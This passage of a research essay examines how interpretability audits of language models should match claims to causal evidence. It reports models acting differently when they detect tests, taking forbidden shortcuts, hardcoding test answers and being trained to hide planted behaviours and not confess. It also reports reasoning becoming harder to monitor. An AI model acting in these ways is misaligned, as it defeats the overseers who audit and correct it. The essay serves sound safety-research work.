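In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic that evaluation awareness was not yet distorting the model's results much, but predicted that later Opus models would get better at spotting tests and mention them less. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models, and that its activations largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic still described the effects on behaviour as modest.

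*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading of a later card, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. It also objects that most of the graders are Claude models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This second objection also applies to the readouts described above, because a version of Mythos Preview described Mythos Preview's activations and a Claude model graded the oracle's descriptions of Opus 4.6.

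By November 2026 the dispute had moved to whether Anthropic was still measuring how evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, the Mythos 5.2 card offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

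A score of 6 is an AI judge's assessment, based on one transcript and its readouts, that awareness shaped a real choice. It doesn't supply the missing estimate, because nobody observes what the model would have done without the awareness. Suppression was meant to provide that comparison. The 43% also can't be compared with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counts single turns by a different rule.

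An outside experiment added evaluation awareness through the prompt instead of suppressing it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it often took a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%.

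This result covers one artificial environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line could also have worked by drawing attention to the model's conduct, and a reminder to behave well might do the same without mentioning a benchmark. But the experiment doesn't need access to the model's activations and can't damage them. If suppressing a test-related direction in Fable 5.2 brought the cheating back while the line was still in the prompt, the two methods would make a much stronger case than either alone. Researchers could run a further check on a model they had deliberately trained to behave differently under test, because they would know the right answer in advance.

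## What audits claim and what evidence each claim needs

An auditor who reports that a component is "for" deception could mean, for example, that it contributed to one deceptive answer or that removing it would stop the model from deceiving anyone. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the other. The table lists five claims an audit might make, the measures that can support each one, and a result that would refute it.

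| Claim | Measures that can support it | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It contributed to this output | Ablation on this prompt, alone and jointly, with later components free to respond and then held at their normal outputs | The component's output on this prompt already equalled the replacement value |
| Removing it would stop the behaviour | Single ablation for one component or joint ablation for a set, compared with suitable controls | The behaviour continues after the removal |
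| Nothing else in the model can produce the behaviour | Ablation followed by a search for prompts and interventions that bring the behaviour back | The behaviour returns by any route |
| The model does this for the stated reason | Changing only the stated reason, in the prompt or in the activations | The output differs from what the stated reason predicts |
| This reading will hold in deployment | Repeating the measurements on the released model, with prompts like those it will meet | The same measurement gives a different answer there |

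A claim about a component's effect on one output always depends on the value used to replace what the component computed. An auditor can reveal a component that has a backup by holding later components fixed while ablating it, but needs joint ablations to find two components that were both supplying the answer.

To find out whether removing particular components would stop a behaviour, the auditor has to remove those components and run the model. Restoration effects and Shapley values can't replace this test, because they draw on runs in which other components are missing as well. The auditor also has to read the new answers, because a model can stop deceiving people simply by losing the ability to write coherent text.

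Experiments cannot prove the claim that nothing else could produce the behaviour. An auditor can only report what they tried and how hard they searched. Producing the behaviour another way even once refutes the claim, but doing so with an ordinary prompt matters more than doing so by forcing an activation, which may switch on a route the model never uses.

Ablation also can't establish a reason, because it doesn't show what a component represents. A more direct test is to change the supposed reason and nothing else. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that does this by editing prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B read a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. After the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b",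 the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names had been misleading it.

Redundancy can hide a reason just as it can hide a component. If the names had been one of two sufficient causes, renaming them would not have changed the answer. The experiment also doesn't identify a component; to do that, the auditor would have to swap the internal value that supposedly represents the names and check that the answer changes as predicted. Even then, more than one explanation might fit the results, as happened with the small XOR networks.

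The deployment claim can also fail if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently during the audit, or if its developer keeps training it afterwards.

### An invented audit

In this invented example, an auditor suspects that feature F, a direction found by a sparse autoencoder, drives deception in a language model. The auditor writes 200 prompts on which the model could gain by lying and counts the deceptive answers. A second feature, G, is often active on the same prompts, so the auditor ablates each feature alone and then both together.

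| Features working | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|
| F and G | 60% |
| G only | 59% |
| F only | 55% |
| Neither | 10% |

In percentage points, the measures for F are:

- Single ablation: 60 − 59 = 1
- Joint ablation with G: 60 − 10 = 50
- Restoring F alone: 55 − 10 = 45
- Shapley value: ½ (45 + 1) = 23
- Interaction with G: 60 − 55 − 59 + 10 = −44

The auditor can report that ablating F alone made no measurable difference, since the rate changed by only one percentage point, or two of the 200 prompts. They can also report that ablating F and G together cut deceptive answers from 60% to 10%, and that either feature alone was enough to keep the rate above 50%.

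The auditors cannot report that F plays no part in deception, that removing F would reduce it, or that F causes 23 points of it. If F's Shapley value meant that F caused 23 points, ablating F would bring the deception rate down to 37%, but the rate stayed at 59%. The auditors also cannot say that only F, or even only the pair, can produce deception, because the model still deceives on 10% of prompts when both are ablated.

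We still don't know whether F contributes in the intact model. To find out, the auditor can ablate each feature while holding the other at its normal output, as with the OR gate. If deception falls sharply in only one of these tests, the feature left intact in that test is the backup. If the deception rate stays near 60% in both, both features were probably supplying the behaviour.

The joint result needs checking too. Suppose 40% of the answers became incoherent when both features were missing. Much of the fall in deceptive answers would then be due to damage to the model rather than greater honesty. And if every prompt offered the model money for lying, F might represent money. The auditor would need some prompts that give a different motive for lying and some that mention money but give no reason to lie. Without those, they should describe F as a feature that affects deceptive answers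 on these prompts, not as a "deception feature".

### Matching claims to levels of causal evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a general rule for matching claims to evidence. They use a scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three levels:

- Association: does A go together with B?
- Intervention: does changing A change B?
- Counterfactual: for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?

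Evidence for a claim at one level doesn't support a claim at the next. Refusal is one example. If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that this intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions. They can't yet say that they have found the refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). If a particular change would have made the model refuse one jailbroken prompt, that result describes only that run.

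Joshi and colleagues place circuit discovery at the level of intervention, because it shows that ablating a circuit changes behaviour on the prompts tested. Researchers often make the stronger claim that the circuit is the key mediator of the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they allow, and which hypotheses their evidence can't distinguish. To meet the last requirement, the auditor in the invented audit would have to state that the four deception rates are consistent with either a backup feature or two features working at once.

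They also argue that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a specified change to a specified run, because a researcher can run the network again on the same prompt with one activation changed. It is much harder to know what the changed activation represents and whether the result applies to other prompts.

The scale doesn't help an auditor choose between single and joint ablation, because both are interventions. An auditor who follows the rule carefully could ablate only F and still miss F's part in the behaviour.

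### Formal tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model each outscore the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the rest of the model's score on a prompt gives no information about the full model's score.
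- Minimality: removing a connection from the circuit matters more than removing a random connection that the researchers have just added to it.

Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. Two came from models that researchers had built to contain a known circuit, and both passed every test. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and the circuit for completing the descriptions in Python code passed only minimality. The Mary-and-John circuit and the circuit for choosing a later year passed none of the tests. Shi and colleagues add that these circuits are still far from random parts of the model.

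Passing these tests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each test assumes that the circuit has the ideal property and checks for evidence against it. A small sample therefore makes passing easier. The equivalence test also measures only how often the circuit beats the full model, not by how much. A circuit that beat the model by 5 on half the prompts and lost by 5 on the other half would pass, even though it never matched the model.

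Researchers disagree about what minimality means. In the 2022 work on the Mary-and-John circuit, researchers could remove other heads before testing whether a head matters, so the backup heads qualified. Shi and colleagues instead remove one connection from an otherwise complete circuit. Removing either input of an OR gate alone makes no difference, so both look unnecessary, and a circuit that includes every redundant part can fail the test. An auditor who wants to know what to remove needs a definition that keeps both inputs.

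### Circuits that serve every task

A circuit can also pass tests of necessity and sufficiency without being specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, including arithmetic, science questions and the Mary-and-John sentences, in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated the effect of every unit and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of units kept in at least half of its examples.

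The results depended on the size of the unit. When the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. When the units were single neurons, ablation mostly harmed the circuit's own task, but the median overlap was 3.9%.

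An audit that claims removing a component would stop a behaviour also needs to check what else the removal stops. Removing a "deception circuit" made of whole MLP blocks might stop deception because it stops most other things too. Comparing this with the removal of a random set of the same size wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, because removing the circuits shared across tasks usually did more damage than removing random sets. A better control would be to remove the circuit for an unrelated task.

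The method used to find the circuit affected the result even more than the task did. Li and Subramani compared two gradient-based methods, measuring the overlap between circuits from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). With heads and MLP blocks as the units, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for one method's circuits for two different tasks. Some of the inconsistency between neurons may also come from redundancy, if interchangeable neurons alternate near the top of the ranking.

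### What changes when training continues

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B while fine-tuning the models on particular tasks. They measured how much a circuit had changed by adding up the changes in the estimated effect of every connection. Attention circuits changed much more than MLP circuits. Even on a gender task where the model started with more than 85% accuracy, fine-tuning replaced many of the important components.

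One criticism of locating the components behind a skill and then training only those is that training might have moved the skill elsewhere, in which case freezing the other components gets in the way. Auditors face a similar problem, because a feature they ablated in an early version of a model may have a different role in the released one. Anthropic's suppression experiments on Mythos Preview, for example, used an early version.

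Some of the apparent movement could be measurement noise, because circuits extracted from different samples of the same data also agreed less for attention than for MLPs. Not every mechanism moves, since Ahmad and colleagues found similar counterweights before and after instruction tuning. Deployment doesn't normally change a model's weights, so it is sensible to repeat the important measurements after the last round of training.

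### Tests with planted behaviours

Researchers can test auditing methods on models in which they have planted a behaviour, because they know what the audit should find. Most of these tests concern tools that read activations or steer a model. They show whether internal evidence helps in practice, but they are only indirectly relevant to the choice between single ablation, joint ablation and Shapley values.

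Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned from example conversations and others from documents describing the behaviour. All were then trained not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as investigator, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

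With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% by having a helper model write many pieces of text for the target to continue, without using the target's internals. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the investigator then followed false leads.

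On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, internal tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly worse. Internal tools can help, as with a model biased against AI regulation. The investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chat, 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoder features, and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. With the features, the investigator saw that some related to AI governance, then confirmed the bias by asking about that topic. But a tool that used only prompts succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

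In other cases the investigator had useful evidence but used it poorly. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing the test answers into its code. The features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore warn that a tool that does well when tested alone may not improve an audit.

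An audit that uses an internal tool may also succeed because of better questioning rather than the internal evidence. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test in *Pando* to separate the two. They trained 720 versions of a 2-billion-parameter model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. Some versions learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An AI agent saw ten decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and predicted the rest. The table shows its accuracy.

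| Extra evidence | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model helped most when it answered truthfully and did slight harm when it didn't. Among the internal tools, only the slope-based methods reliably helped, and relevance patching, a refinement of them, did best. Zhong and colleagues explained this by examining the scores each tool gave to the listed facts. Whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2% for the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into predicted words. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which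 fact was being scored.

Of these tests, Pando is the most relevant to ablation, because slopes estimate the effect of changing one thing at a time. It gives some reason to prefer estimates of causal effect to descriptions of what a model represents, but it did not compare single with joint ablation.

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to read from activations. Karvonen and colleagues used their prompt-editing system to collect thousands of behaviours that nobody had planted. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. Three tools that describe activations gave it no advantage over reading the conversation, and changing the predictor, the prompts and the settings didn't help.

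The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the causal link was explicit in only 0.6% of one tool's descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, which makes it stand out. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. They excluded steering and patching from the comparison because a predictor that could intervene would be close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The negative result therefore doesn't apply to ablation.

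The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects the result. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) taught the original model the rules from 80 of the Pando models by a different method, training it on pairs of better and worse answers. The released versions had lost some of their ability to chat, and their written reasoning looked unlike the original model's. Retraining largely fixed both problems. Where retraining restored more of the general ability, the logit lens also tended to recover more of the rule, so the lens's poor result in Pando may partly reflect damage to the models.

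A further audit covered 163 medical models with a planted bias about a patient's sex, age or race. An activation-reading tool detected more of the race bias in models that kept more of their medical accuracy, but less of the sex bias in models that kept more of their chat ability. These correlations don't show that preserving a model's abilities makes its biases easier or harder to find, but they are a good reason to test an auditing tool on models trained in several ways.

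### How much weight to give internal evidence

Some researchers would insist on testing sets of components, as Mueller and the 2022 work on name movers recommend. The invented audit supports them, because ablating F alone would have led the auditors to conclude that F wasn't involved. But nobody can test every set, and a search for the most damaging one can find combinations that never matter in normal use.

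Others treat interactions as information in their own right. The interaction of −44 is arguably the most useful number in the invented audit, because it gives the auditor a reason to examine F and G as a pair. Fakhar and Hilgetag used interactions this way. But an interaction alone can't distinguish a backup from a standing counterweight, since both can produce the same value.

The argument for behavioural tests is that they often work better. Prompt-based tools performed best in AuditBench, and anyone who can sample from a model can test an explanation by editing the prompt. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a related position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress empirically. By that standard, an internal tool has to beat simpler methods at a real task.

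The main reason not to rely on behaviour alone is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, raises this worry in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey adds that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

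A middle position is to use internal tools as one line of evidence among several. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues took this approach in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Their tool pairs an activation verbalizer, which describes an activation in words, with a second model that reconstructs the activation from that description. They checked the tool's suggestions with other interpretability methods and by changing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues are less impressed by the tool as a source of ideas, because in all four of the published case studies they examined, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

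Checking one method against another helps only if they would miss different things. In the Space Invaders network, single lesions and activity recordings missed the same things. If F really represented money, a classifier trained on the auditor's 200 prompts could still use it to predict deception, and ablating F with G could still reduce deception. The two results would agree even though the label was wrong.
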